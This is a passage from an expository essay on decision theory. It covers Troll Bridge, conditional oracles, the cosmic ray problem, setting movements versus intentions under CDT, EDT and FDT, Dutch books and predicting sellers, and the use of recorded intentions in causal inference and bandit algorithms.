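2. The agent then knew that crossing would bring 0, and it can easily prove that staying brings 0.5. If its logic is consistent, it didn't cross because crossing looked better.
3. So it crossed because it was exploring, or because of the chicken rule, or because its logic is inconsistent.
4. The chicken rule makes it cross only if it has ruled out crossing. But a proof that it won't cross would trigger the rule and make it cross, so this too can happen only if its logic is inconsistent.
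5. In every case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, just as C says.
6. So if C has a proof, C is true. The agent can establish this by examining its own code and the troll's rule.
7. By Löb's theorem, which also drove the five-and-ten proof, the agent can therefore prove C.

Once the agent has proved C, it no longer chooses to cross, whatever it believed at the start. An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, receiving a payoff of 1 in almost every round, and then find the proof and stop.

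The agent's refusal does not come from weighing the danger. If the explosion left the agent with 0.499999, the same proof would go through, and the agent would still give up a safe crossing worth 1 to avoid losing a millionth. It is certain that a deliberate crossing would end in an explosion, so it does not reason that its logic is probably consistent and the risk is worth taking. Yet if its logic is consistent, no deliberate crossing would end in an explosion.

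One commenter on Demski's essay thought the reasoning was sane, at least for an agent that relies entirely on proofs. Such an agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea, which means proving that its own logic is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that, so the bridge would indeed explode. Demski replied that a chess player considering an unusual move shouldn't reason that she would have to be mad to play it, and that a mad player would go on to lose. She has to work out where the move leads, assuming she is sane, before she can tell whether it is mad. Otherwise she might reject a good move only because she never plays it. The same reply applies to Eve, who rejects the $100 because only a damaged brain would lead her to take it.

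An agent needs the chicken rule or something like it to block circular proofs against taking the $10, but in Troll Bridge, having such a rule leaves the agent open to a circular proof against crossing the bridge.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests letting the agent keep both ordinary conditional expectations and a separate set of expectations about what would happen if it acted, which it uses to choose. He argues that the two sets should agree in real situations, because a bookmaker could otherwise offer the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But logic alone should not force them to agree. An agent like this could prove C and still expect a good result from crossing, so step 2 fails and the proof of C does not go through. The expected value of crossing can then be 1 in both sets. Demski says he has not yet constructed such an agent. He would need a rule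 that makes the two sets converge through learning without linking them so closely that the proof works again.

### Conditional oracles

Taylor's own solution keeps EDT and makes the random moves imaginary. It starts from the observation that an agent who is certain to take the $5 can believe anything about the $10. If she has any chance of taking the $10, however small, her conditional expectation for it is exactly right.

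The construction uses a conditional oracle, an idealised device that compares conditional probabilities. A program can use the oracle to compare its probability of winning given that it takes the $10 with its probability of winning given that it takes the $5. It then takes the note for which the oracle reports the higher probability. In Taylor's simplified version, taking the $10 counts as winning and taking the $5 as losing.

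The oracle has to be right about programs that consult it, including the one making the query. To avoid paradoxes, Taylor allows its answers to be random and looks for a probability distribution over all possible sets of answers. The distribution must be accurate about how programs behave when their oracle follows that distribution. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because if the oracle's answers always favour the $5, the program never takes the $10. The chance of winning given that it takes the $10 is then zero divided by zero, and no answer about it counts as inaccurate.

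Taylor therefore tests each candidate distribution by approaching it through a limit:

1. Choose a nearby distribution in which every possible set of answers has some probability. Some of these answers favour the $10 and others the $5, so the program has some chance of taking each note.
2. Work out which answers would be accurate if the oracle followed this nearby distribution. No probability of taking a note is zero, so the comparison between the notes is well defined.
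3. Repeat this for a sequence of distributions that come closer and closer to the candidate.
4. Accept the candidate only if the accurate answers come closer and closer to it as well, or if it is an average of several limits reached in this way.

Taylor proved that at least one distribution always passes the test.

To see what the test does to the two notes, let the program's chance of taking the $10 be 1/10, then 1/100, then 1/1,000. At the third stage the expected value of taking the $10 is

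(1/1,000 × $10) / (1/1,000) = $10,

and it is $10 at every other stage too. The accurate answer is therefore always "take the $10". An oracle that always favours the $5 fails the test, because the answers along the sequence never approach it. The only kind of oracle that passes favours the $10, and the program takes the $10 with certainty. It never has to pay for a real experiment, because the random moves occur only in the calculation. Taylor compares the method to trembling-hand equilibrium, a concept from game theory that also relies on vanishingly rare mistakes.

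The method runs into difficulty when there are more than two actions. Taylor handled three actions by splitting the agent into two programs, a gatekeeper and a chooser. The gatekeeper either ends the game with 0 or hands control to the chooser, which picks 0.5 or 1. The gatekeeper should hand over control and the chooser should pick 1. But Taylor found that an oracle can also pass the test when the gatekeeper hands over control and the chooser always picks 0.5.

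This happens because the imaginary mistakes can be correlated. Suppose the chooser becomes less and less likely to pick 1 along the sequence, but whenever it would pick 1, there is a 60% chance that the gatekeeper ends the game. Given that the chooser would pick 1, the expected value is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than 0.5. In the limit the gatekeeper never ends the game, but the chooser still picks 0.5 because of the chance that it might. Taylor thought that an oracle with more than two possible answers might fix the three-action case, but considered the problem serious for sequences of decisions and for games in which several players share a payoff.

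A troll could also exploit the limit by consulting the oracle and blowing up the bridge if the agent crosses when she had less than an even chance of crossing. If the oracle is close to one that always advises staying, crossings are rare and can all end in explosions, so the accurate advice is to stay. If it is close to one that always advises crossing, the bridge is safe and the accurate advice is to cross. The always-stay and always-cross oracles can therefore both pass the test, which does not favour the better one.

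The cosmic ray problem has the same structure if Eve ranks movements. The chance of an imaginary random move goes to zero, but the chance of a ray stays fixed at p. Consider an oracle that always tells her to settle on the $1. Close to that oracle, a ray causes nearly every case in which she takes the $100, so taking the $100 is worth about −$900 and the oracle passes. An oracle that always tells her to settle on the $100 also passes.

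If Eve ranks intentions, and rays can strike only between her intention and her hand's movement, the limit gives a single answer. Each intention has the same value at every stage, however rarely she forms it, so if p is below one half, only an oracle that favours the $100 can pass. Eve then has a well-defined reason to change her mind, even if she starts out certain that she will intend to take the $1.

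## Setting the movement, the intention or the decision procedure

CDT and FDT both recommend taking the $100 in the cosmic ray problem, whatever Eve expects herself to do, because under both theories she sets a variable from outside. But she still has to know whether that variable is her movement, her intention, or the decision procedure behind it.

### Three places to intervene

Let F be the output of Eve's decision procedure, I her intention, A her movement, R the ray and U the value of the outcome to her. If rays strike only between the intention and the movement, the chain is

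F → I → A → U,

with two more arrows, from R to A because a ray reverses her movement, and from R to U because she has to pay for the check-up. The joint probability is

P(F, I, R, A, U) = P(F) × P(I | F) × P(R) × P(A | I, R) × P(U | A, R).

Yudkowsky and Soares define CDT with a variable for how the agent's body behaves, so setting that variable deletes P(A | I, R), as it did for the lift. A ray can redirect Eve's hand only through that factor. P(R) stays, so she still expects to pay 1,000p for check-ups, where p is the chance of a ray, but in the calculation she always gets the note she chose.

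Setting the intention I removes the factor P(I | F) but keeps P(A | I, R), so a ray can still reverse the movement. The resulting values are the same as those shminux found for attempts. Setting the decision procedure F also gives these values if Eve always intends what her procedure recommends.

| Variable set | Value of the $100 | Value of the $1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 100 − 1,000p | 1 − 1,000p | 99 |
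| Intention | 100 − 1,099p | 1 − 901p | 99 × (1 − 2p) |
| Procedure's output | 100 − 1,099p | 1 − 901p | 99 × (1 − 2p) |

When rays are rare, all three methods recommend the $100, but only the last two count the risk of ending up with the wrong note. Ignoring that risk can lose Eve money even if p is below one half. Suppose that rays strike only people who intend to take the $100, and strike 20% of them. Setting the movement leaves Eve's intention as uncertain as before, so the chance of a ray is the same for both notes and the $100 still looks $99 better. If we set the intention instead, aiming for the $100 is worth −$119.80 and aiming for the $1 is worth $1. CDT is supposed to count whatever the agent's choice causes, and here Eve's decision causes the danger, so CDT itself gives its defenders a reason to set the intention.

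Setting the intention has the same fault if the rays strike earlier, between the procedure's output and the intention. It deletes the factor through which the rays act, so intending to take the $100 appears to be worth 100 − 1,000p, while setting F still gives 100 − 1,099p. In general, setting a variable leaves out the risk that something will disturb that variable or an earlier one, but keeps the risk of later disturbances.

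A ray might also garble Eve's memory before she deliberates, which gives her procedure a different input. Yudkowsky and Soares use a separate variable for the procedure's output on each input. In their analysis of the smoking lesion problem, the agent doesn't know whether she has the desires that the lesion causes, so she can't tell which of two such variables controls her. Smoking is better by $1,000 times the probability that the variable she sets is the one in control. By the same reasoning, if garbling has probability p, the advantage of the $100 for Eve is 99 × (1 − p).

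So far F has differed from I only because something might come between them, but they also differ when someone else models the procedure. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor forecasts the procedure's output with 99% accuracy, and the agent then slips 2% of the time in a way the predictor can't foresee. Let c be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full.

| Variable set | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
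|---|---|---|
| Movement | c × $1,000,000 | c × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Intention | c × $1,000,000 + $20 | c × $1,000,000 + $980 |
| Procedure's output | $990,020 | $10,980 |

Someone who ranks intentions instead of movements because her hands are unreliable can therefore still take both boxes. The possibility of a slip gives her no reason to treat the prediction as varying with her choice.

### Supposing a different output

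Setting F raises a separate difficulty because a decision procedure, as Yudkowsky and Soares understand it, is a mathematical function. If Eve's function gives "take the $100" for her beliefs, it could not have given "take the $1", just as 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT requires her to suppose this kind of falsehood. When mathematicians reason from a false supposition, they accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. If Eve reasoned that way, she could conclude that the output "take the $1" would make her a millionaire.

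Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't have Eve suppose something that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses the $1 here". In the cosmic ray problem this would change nothing, because nobody else's behaviour depends on Eve's procedure. The difference matters when other people use the same procedure. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable but is very glad to exist, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. If he supposed only that he himself was the kind of agent who stays childless, his father's decision would not change.

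Schwarz also points out that even if FDT recommends an act, the agent may never perform it. FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers because a blackmailer who reliably predicts the refusal would leave the agent alone, but an agent who is never blackmailed never refuses. Schwarz recommends saying that FDT evaluates the decision procedure's output, and dropping any claim about what would happen if the agent acted. Slips are a more ordinary reason to avoid such claims, since Eve still takes the $1 with probability p when her procedure outputs "$100". Yudkowsky and Soares allow for slips when they compare the agent and predictor to two calculators and note that a cosmic ray could change what one of them displays. This would not change the answer to the sum or what the other calculator displays.

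### Interventions the agent can make

Glymour and Meek suggest in *Conditioning and Intervening* that EDT and CDT differ only over whether an act counts as an intervention. Stern develops the idea in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, where each option is an "intervention to act", a separate event that is certain to cause the act and has no causes among the other variables in the model. By a standard axiom, the causal Markov condition, two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or the agent already has evidence about one of their common effects. An intervention to smoke is therefore not evidence of a gene for smoking, and someone who conditions on the intervention will smoke, as CDT recommends.

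Eve's intention occupies nearly the same position in her chain as one of Stern's interventions. It comes before the movement, and if rays strike only after she forms it, it is independent of them. But Stern's interventions guarantee the act, whereas an intention may fail to produce it. Stern also describes weaker "manipulations", which influence a variable but leave its other causes some effect on it. He uses them for uncertain evidence about the future, but they would also suit an agent who can't reliably carry out her intentions.

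An intervention can be independent of the other causes and still have no bearing on what the agent should choose. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz supposes that random electrical fluctuations in an agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. The fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, since they break the link between the act and her character, but their effects are irrelevant to her choice because she has no control over them. A ray that moves Eve's hand is an intervention of this kind. If she conditioned on it, taking the $100 would be worth −$900, but she can't decide to be hit by a ray.

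An option must therefore respond to the agent's beliefs and desires, which creates the opposite problem. If a robot's beliefs and desires completely determine what it does, nothing independent is left to serve as the intervention, yet the robot still has decisions to make. Schwarz adds in *IDT again* that in Newcomb's problem the agent's decision can hardly be independent of the prediction, because she expects the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides. Eve needs less than full independence. Her intention can have any number of causes, provided that none of them is connected with the ray. This condition holds for rays that act between her intention and her hand, but fails for rays that alter the intention itself. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, considers agents' confidence that they are intervening. He argues that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework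 fails, then offers a general theory.

Even a ray that strikes late can be correlated with the intention in Eve's beliefs if she is unsure of the chances. Schwarz credits this point to Stern and explains it with an abstract example, adapted here to Eve's case. Suppose she gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, she has a 90% chance of intending to take the $100 and rays strike 20% of the time, while on the second, she has a 10% chance of intending to take it and there are no rays. Intention and ray are independent on each hypothesis. But if she intends to take the $100, she becomes 90% confident of the hypothesis with rays, so the probability of a ray is 18%, compared with 2% if she intends to take the $1.

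| Method | Intending the $100 | Intending the $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the intention | −$97.82 | −$17.02 |
| Work out the value under each hypothesis, then average by present credence | −$9.90 | −$89.10 |

Stern's remedy is the calculation in the second row, which recommends the $100. This calculation treats Eve's uncertainty about the chances as a fact her choice can't alter. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, a short account for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, concludes that it isn't clear whether causal models alone give a decision-maker reason to treat her interventions as irrelevant to what they don't cause.

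Foreknowledge produces a similar correlation. In an example Stern credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. An infallible crystal ball shows you that your door will be down tomorrow. If you kick it down yourself, the chance that the burglar chose your house is about one in a thousand, but if you don't, the chance is plausibly high. Your kick has no effect on his choice. The two are correlated because you already know that the door will be down, which is an effect they have in common. Stern proposes updating as if something unconnected with either had brought the door down, which leaves you no reason to kick it.

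Eve's movement is likewise a common effect of her intention and the ray. If the crystal ball shows her holding the $1, then intending to take the $1 implies that no ray strikes, so that intention is worth $1. Intending to take the $100 implies that a ray strikes, so that intention is worth −$999. With Stern's method, the chance of a ray stays at p, so both intentions are worth 1 − 1,000p. Stern doesn't commit himself to the causal verdict about the door, and many people would kick it.

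### A shooter whose hands may tremble

When a ray strikes late, with known chances and no foreknowledge, conditioning on the intention gives the same answer as setting it. The answers differ if whatever causes the slip also influences the decision. In a 2012 paper on regret and instability, James Joyce discussed an agent who is deciding whether to shoot someone. In his example, 20% of people have a lesion that makes their hands tremble. Of those people, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else.

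Among 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion and 160 of them would shoot. Of the other 800, only 80 would. So 160 of the 240 people who would shoot have the lesion, and

P(lesion | shoots) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3.

Of the 760 who wouldn't shoot, 40 have the lesion, or about 5%. Suppose that agents with trembling hands always miss and those with steady hands always hit, and that a hit is worth 10 to the agent, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. If she sets the hit itself, she expects 10. If she sets the attempt and leaves the chance of the lesion at 20%, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If she conditions on the attempt, shooting is worth 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 30, or about −16.7. An onlooker would expect this last value for someone known only to have fired.

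Under CDT, she should shoot if she regards herself as a typical member of this population, because 2 is more than 0. But as she leans towards shooting, she learns something about herself.

| Her credence that she will shoot | Chance that she has the lesion | Value of shooting under CDT | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 7.9 | shooting |
| 24% | 20% | 2 | shooting |
| 32% | 25% | 0 | either |
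| 100% | 67% | −16.7 | not shooting |

Unlike Eve's beliefs under EDT, which reinforced themselves, the shooter's beliefs push her back towards the threshold. In Joyce's procedure, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, an agent revises her credences until she is indifferent between all the acts she still thinks she might perform. The shooter reaches that point when she is about 32% confident that she will shoot, and CDT then permits either act.

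Andy Egan used cases of this kind against CDT, arguing that shooting is plainly irrational for someone who would probably miss. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, replies that Egan judges the theory by a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the one the theory uses. He accepts that CDT can recommend an act that looks worse than the alternative as soon as the agent has decided on it. Because deciding means forming an intention, he regards this as a problem about how intentions change. The problem is hard to avoid in the shooter's case. Once she intends to shoot, her estimate of the chance of missing rises to two thirds, which gives her reason to abandon the intention. But abandoning it is evidence that she has steady hands, which makes shooting attractive again.

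Risk aversion might settle the matter. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that in a related group of unstable cases CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. The shooter is close enough to the threshold that risk aversion could change her choice. If she weighted the 20% chance of a miss as a risk-neutral agent would weight any chance above 25%, she would keep her gun in its holster from the start.

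Ranking attempts is therefore only part of an answer to unreliable execution. It makes the agent count the risk of trembling, but doesn't settle whether she should use the risk for people in general or for people who decide as she does. If FDT treats this lesion like the one in the smoking problem, it gives the same recommendation as CDT, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning.

### Betting on one's own slips

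Agents who calculate in the wrong way may be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that they accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski argues that a bookmaker can exploit any gap between what an agent expects given an act and what she expects if she sets it. His example is Death in Damascus. While choosing, a CDT agent thinks she has a 50% chance of escaping Death, so she pays 1 unit for a ticket that pays 3 if she survives. Once she has acted, she is sure that Death has predicted her correctly. The bookmaker then offers her half a unit to cancel the ticket, and she agrees, which leaves her half a unit poorer whatever happens.

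Alex Appel objected that the trick fails in a version of the cosmic ray problem. An agent can take the left path, worth 0, or the right path, worth −10, and loses 1,000 if a ray strikes her. She nearly always goes left, so going right is a sign of a ray. The right path is therefore worth about −10 if she sets it and about −1,010 if she conditions on it. To profit from this gap, the bookmaker needs her to go right. Suppose he charges 1 unit for a ticket that pays 12 if she goes right and no ray has struck her. With the ticket, the right path is worth about −10 − 1 + 12 = 1. She now has a good reason to take it, so going right is no longer a sign of a ray and the gap disappears.

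Demski replied with bets too small to change her path. He let a ray strike once in a million choices and let her take the right path through exploration once in a billion. The bookmaker makes two offers:

- Before she decides, she can pay 1 millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 units if she goes right and a ray has struck.
- While she is deciding, she can receive 0.1 millionths for promising to pay 2 units in that same event.

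Almost every ray sends her to the right, so she values the ticket at about 2 millionths of a unit and buys it. While deciding, she plans to go left. If she sets her movement to "left", she can't also go right, so the promise seems to cost nothing and she makes it. If a ray sends her right, the two payments of 2 units cancel. She loses 0.9 millionths of a unit in every case. This assumes that a ray changes her path but not her answer to the bookmaker.

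An agent who evaluates attempts would buy the ticket, which is worth twice its price, and refuse to make the promise. Even if she tries to go left, a ray sends her right once in a million choices, so the promise has an expected cost of 2 millionths, twenty times what the bookmaker offers for it.

Demski presents the loss as a problem for CDT, but an EDT agent who ranks movements would suffer it too. Given that she goes left, she certainly doesn't go right, so the promise looks as free under conditioning as it does under setting. In both cases, her mistake is to treat her path as certain when she chooses, even though she allowed for a ray when she bought the ticket. Whether she makes the promise depends on what she sets and where the ray strikes.

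| Variable set | Ray strikes on the way to the movement | Ray strikes as the intention forms |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Makes the promise and loses | Makes the promise and loses |
| Intention | Refuses | Makes the promise and loses |
| Procedure's output | Refuses | Refuses |

Demski later replaced the argument with a more careful one. The bookmaker picks an act for which the agent's conditional and causal expectations differ, and sells her a ticket that has an effect only if she performs it. The ticket is worth more than its price by her conditional expectations, but worthless or worse by her causal ones. While she is deciding, he offers to buy it back for less than she paid. If she performs the act, she now judges the ticket by her causal expectations and sells. If she does something else, the ticket is void, so she sells it then too. The argument works only if the act has nonzero probability,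 and the less probable the act, the less she can lose.

When that probability comes from late rays, an agent who ranks attempts can refuse the final trade. Deciding on something else doesn't void her ticket, because she may still slip into the act, so she won't sell at a loss. The shooter can't protect herself this way. Suppose that before she decides, she pays 4 cents for a ticket on which she receives $1 if she shoots and has the lesion, and pays $1 if she shoots and doesn't have it. With the original figures, its expected value is 0.16 − 0.08 = 8 cents. While she is deciding, the bookmaker offers her 1 cent to take it back. If she is going to shoot, CDT gives a 20% to 25% chance of the lesion, so she expects the ticket to lose money and accepts. If she isn't going to shoot, the ticket is void and she accepts too. She loses 3 cents either way, even though she ranked attempts throughout.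 If she had conditioned on the attempt, she would have kept the ticket whenever she decided to shoot, and the loss would not be certain.

### A seller who predicts

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a way to take money from followers of CDT that doesn't rely on slips. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

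Any box he buys contains $3 with probability 0.25, so he should expect to lose 25 cents, and under EDT he buys nothing. Under CDT, however, his choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. Since the seller left at most one box empty, his credences that each box is full add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box therefore seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

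The seller can turn the expected loss into a certain one by making an earlier offer. On Monday, after making her prediction, she lets the buyer pay 20 cents to avoid seeing the boxes on Tuesday. He knows he would buy one on Tuesday, and on Monday he regards that purchase as an ordinary future event with an expected loss of 25 cents, so he pays. He could have kept his 20 cents by refusing both offers.

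Setting his intention instead of his movement doesn't help him, because the seller's forecast is fixed before he forms the intention. Setting the output of his decision procedure does help, since the forecast varies with it. Slips also help a little. Suppose the seller forecasts which box he means to buy, her errors are split equally between the other box and no purchase, and his slips lead him to the other box. That box is full with probability 0.875, so a slip gains him about $1.63 on average. He makes money on average if he slips more than about 13% of the time. But the seller can respond by lowering the prize in each box from $3 to $2.20. Someone who slips 15% of the time then loses about 24 cents on average, and CDT still tells him to buy.

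Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a deliberate form of the same defence, in which the buyer tosses a coin that the seller can't predict. They reply that CDT never strictly prefers the coin, and that the seller could leave both boxes empty if she saw him toss it. A causal theorist might add a test of ratifiability, but none of the three options passes, because a buyer who had settled on either box would prefer the other. If the buyer adopts on Tuesday the policy he would have chosen on Monday, he saves the 20 cents but not the 25 cents in the original offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer see more promise in letting him hold several probability distributions at once and judge each box by the least favourable one. He then buys nothing, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

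They call the original offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives little weight to comparisons of what followers of each theory earn, because for almost any two theories there are possible cases in which either does better. He describes a series of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. This is a good answer to the argument that one-boxers end up rich, but it is less effective against the Monday offer, where the buyer's loss doesn't depend on comparing him with anyone else.

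## Intentions as evidence in causal inference and machine learning

An agent chooses her intention, but it can also be useful as data, because people's plans often reflect facts that nobody has measured. Medical researchers routinely record plans and actions separately, since patients in clinical trials don't always take their assigned treatment.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 patients to a new drug and another 1,000 to no drug. In the first group, 600 patients take the drug and 400, who are sicker on average, do not. Nobody in the second group can get it.

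| Patients | Number | Recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug group, took it | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Drug group, didn't take it | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Whole drug group | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| No-drug group | 1,000 | 480 | 48% |

The effect of assignment is the difference in recovery rates between the two groups as the researchers formed them, whatever the patients then did. Here it is 60% − 48% = 12 percentage points. The effect of treatment received is the difference the drug makes to the people who take it. Comparing the 600 patients who took the drug with the 1,400 who didn't, of whom 43% recovered, overstates this effect. The gap is 37 points, but much of it exists because the sicker patients avoided the drug.

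Random assignment allows a better estimate. About 600 people in the no-drug group would have taken the drug if offered it, and about 400 would not. If assignment affects recovery only through the drug, about 120 of those 400 recovered, as in the drug group. The other 360 recoveries came from the 600 who would have taken it, so their recovery rate without the drug was 60%. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate of people willing to take it from 60% to 80%. Dividing the 12-point effect of assignment by 0.6, the share of the drug group who took the drug, gives the same 20-point increase.

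A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug should use the 12 points if her patients are like those in the trial. Prescribing is an attempt, like the hiker's jump, so its value has to account for the chance that the patient won't take the drug. A patient who is sure to take the drug, and who resembles those who took it, should use the 20 points. The trial can't show what the drug would do for people like the 400 who avoided it, because none of them took it.

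### The treatment selected and the treatment applied

When people choose their own treatment, there is no random assignment to fall back on. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, provides a notation for such cases that separates the treatment a person would have received from the one she gets. It has three variables:

- T* is the treatment that she or her doctor selects, before anyone administers anything.
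- F is the regime. It is 1 if someone makes her take the treatment, 0 if someone prevents her from taking it, and "idle" if nobody interferes.
- T is the treatment applied. It equals T* in the idle regime and F in the other two.

F represents a decision by whoever is using the data, so unlike T*, it has no probability distribution. Setting F to 1 has the same effect as the intervention do(T = 1), except that T* remains in the model after the intervention overrides it.

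Dawid's example is taking aspirin for headaches, which tend to last longer when they come in the evening than in the morning. To put numbers on it, suppose that half of all headaches come in the evening. Without aspirin, evening headaches last four hours and morning headaches two, and aspirin shortens either kind by an hour. People select aspirin for 80% of evening headaches and 20% of morning ones. The average length of a headache is then as follows.

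| | Takes aspirin | Doesn't take aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Selected aspirin (T* = 1) | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Selected no aspirin (T* = 0) | 1.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

If nobody interferes, people do what they selected, so a researcher sees only the 2.6 and the 2.4. Aspirin then appears to lengthen headaches by 12 minutes, although each row shows that it shortens them by an hour. Statisticians usually call the difference within the top row the effect of treatment on the treated. Dawid prefers "the effect on those selected for treatment", since one of the two figures is for people who selected aspirin and did not take it.

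The data from the idle regime would be enough if T* gave no information about how long a headache would last once the treatment was fixed. Dawid calls this condition ignorability, and it fails here because selecting aspirin is a sign of an evening headache. Nobody can test for ignorability with these data, because the test requires the two missing figures. The usual way to guarantee ignorability is to let a randomising device select the treatment.

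One could also measure the missing figures directly by asking people what they have selected and then making some of them do the opposite. The cosmic ray does something similar when it sends Eve's hand to the note she did not intend to take. But it makes a poor experiment because it also adds a $1,000 bill whenever it strikes.

### The greedy casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a case in which an agent triples its winnings by finding the missing figures. A casino has two slot machines. Its managers have learned that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the lights on a machine are blinking, although the gamblers don't realise this. Half of the gamblers are drunk, the lights blink half the time, and the two are independent. The managers install machines that detect drunkenness and set the chance of winning accordingly.

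| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The law requires the machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors test this by sending gamblers to machines at random. Each machine pays out in (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of these trials, so the casino passes. But gamblers who follow their inclinations win only 15% of the time on either machine, because in every row they choose the worse one.

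A gambler who wants to do better can't see how the lights affect her and may not know how drunk she is, but she does know which machine she is inclined to play. Averaging the rows with the same inclination gives a table like the one for aspirin.

| Inclination | Plays machine 1 | Plays machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Machine 2 | 45% | 15% |

She should therefore always play the other machine, and she will win 45% of the time. In the notation used for Eve, with I now standing for the inclination, the rule is to choose the action a that maximises

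E[U | I = i, do(A = a)].

The rule conditions on the inclination and sets the action. Conditioning on the action alone gives 15% for both machines, as in the data on ordinary gamblers, and setting the action alone gives 30% for both, as in the inspectors' trial. Neither calculation gives her a reason to prefer one machine to the other, even with unlimited data.

Like the tickle in Eells's defence of EDT, the inclination depends on the hidden cause and is something she can notice. The disagreement between EDT and CDT matters little once she takes the inclination into account. If her data include people who played against their inclinations because of a coin toss, conditioning on both the inclination and the action gives the same 45%. A follower of either theory who ignores her inclination will do worse.

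The paper's method for collecting those data is to interrupt people just before they play, record the machine they were going to choose, and then pick a machine for them at random. Its simulations compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among slot machines. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each machine's payout rate, draws a rate from each distribution, and plays the machine with the highest draw. The first version ignored which machine the player was inclined to choose. The second kept separate records for each inclination. The third did the same but also started with the payout rates of gamblers who had followed their inclinations, and gave extra weight to whichever machine looked better.

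Regret measures how far an algorithm falls short of always playing the better machine given the gambler's state and the lights. The figures are averages over 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays each.

| Version | Regret in the casino | Regret with a second set of payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Records the inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Records it and starts with existing data | 0.9 | 4.7 |

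The first figure is almost exactly what guessing would produce, since guessing wins 30% of the time instead of 45% and so loses 0.15 × 1,000 = 150. Most of the improvement comes from recording the inclination. The existing data also help because they already supply the 15% figures, leaving only the other two cells of the table to learn.

With the second set of payouts, observational and experimental data favour different machines. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but in a randomised trial machine 2 pays out more often, 37.5% of the time compared with 35% for machine 1. The best policy is again to go against the inclination. People inclined towards machine 1 win 60% of the time on machine 2, and people inclined towards machine 2 win 30% of the time on machine 1, so the policy wins 45% of the time on average.

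### Later work on the same idea

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) extends the rule to sequences of decisions and calls the rule's two variables the intended action and the realized action. In one example, software controls the stock of a shop whose manager responds to conditions that the software can't observe. In each period, following the manager's intended decision earns a reward with probability 10%, and doing the opposite earns it with probability 90%. The monograph proves that the best policy that uses intentions is never worse than the best policy that ignores them, since a policy that has access to an intention can disregard it. The two are equally good if nothing hidden affects both the intention and the reward. Consulting the manager every time makes the system less autonomous, so the monograph also gives a method for planning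 when the software may consult her only a limited number of times.

The monograph acknowledges that people change their minds while deliberating, and counts only the last choice before acting as the intention. This is awkward for a gambler who knows the rule of reversing her intention, because if she is certain she will reverse a choice, she hasn't settled on it. Similarly, someone who knows he won't drink Kavka's toxin can't intend to drink it. "Inclination" is therefore a better word than "intention" for what the casino data contain. The inclination is useful only as long as drink and blinking lights continue to shape it. If she begins choosing her starting machine by an imaginary coin toss, she will win only 30% of the time by reversing the result.

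Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask what else researchers could learn by recording one value of a variable and imposing another. In their example, software issues speeding tickets from traffic video, and auditors suspect that it penalises certain colours of car. Colour might also affect speed, perhaps because other drivers react differently to a red car. To separate the colour's effect on the software from its effect on speed, the auditors take footage of a blue car and recolour it red. The car still moves as a blue car does, but the software receives footage of a red one. If the software now issues more tickets, the colour itself must be responsible.

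Such experiments can reveal only so much, because each person or object can go through a given process only once. Researchers can find out what a gambler inclined towards machine 1 wins on machine 2, but not what the same play would have won on machine 1. Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that determines whether an experiment could sample any given combination of real and hypothetical quantities. Their later paper, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), examines what else researchers can calculate once they have such data.

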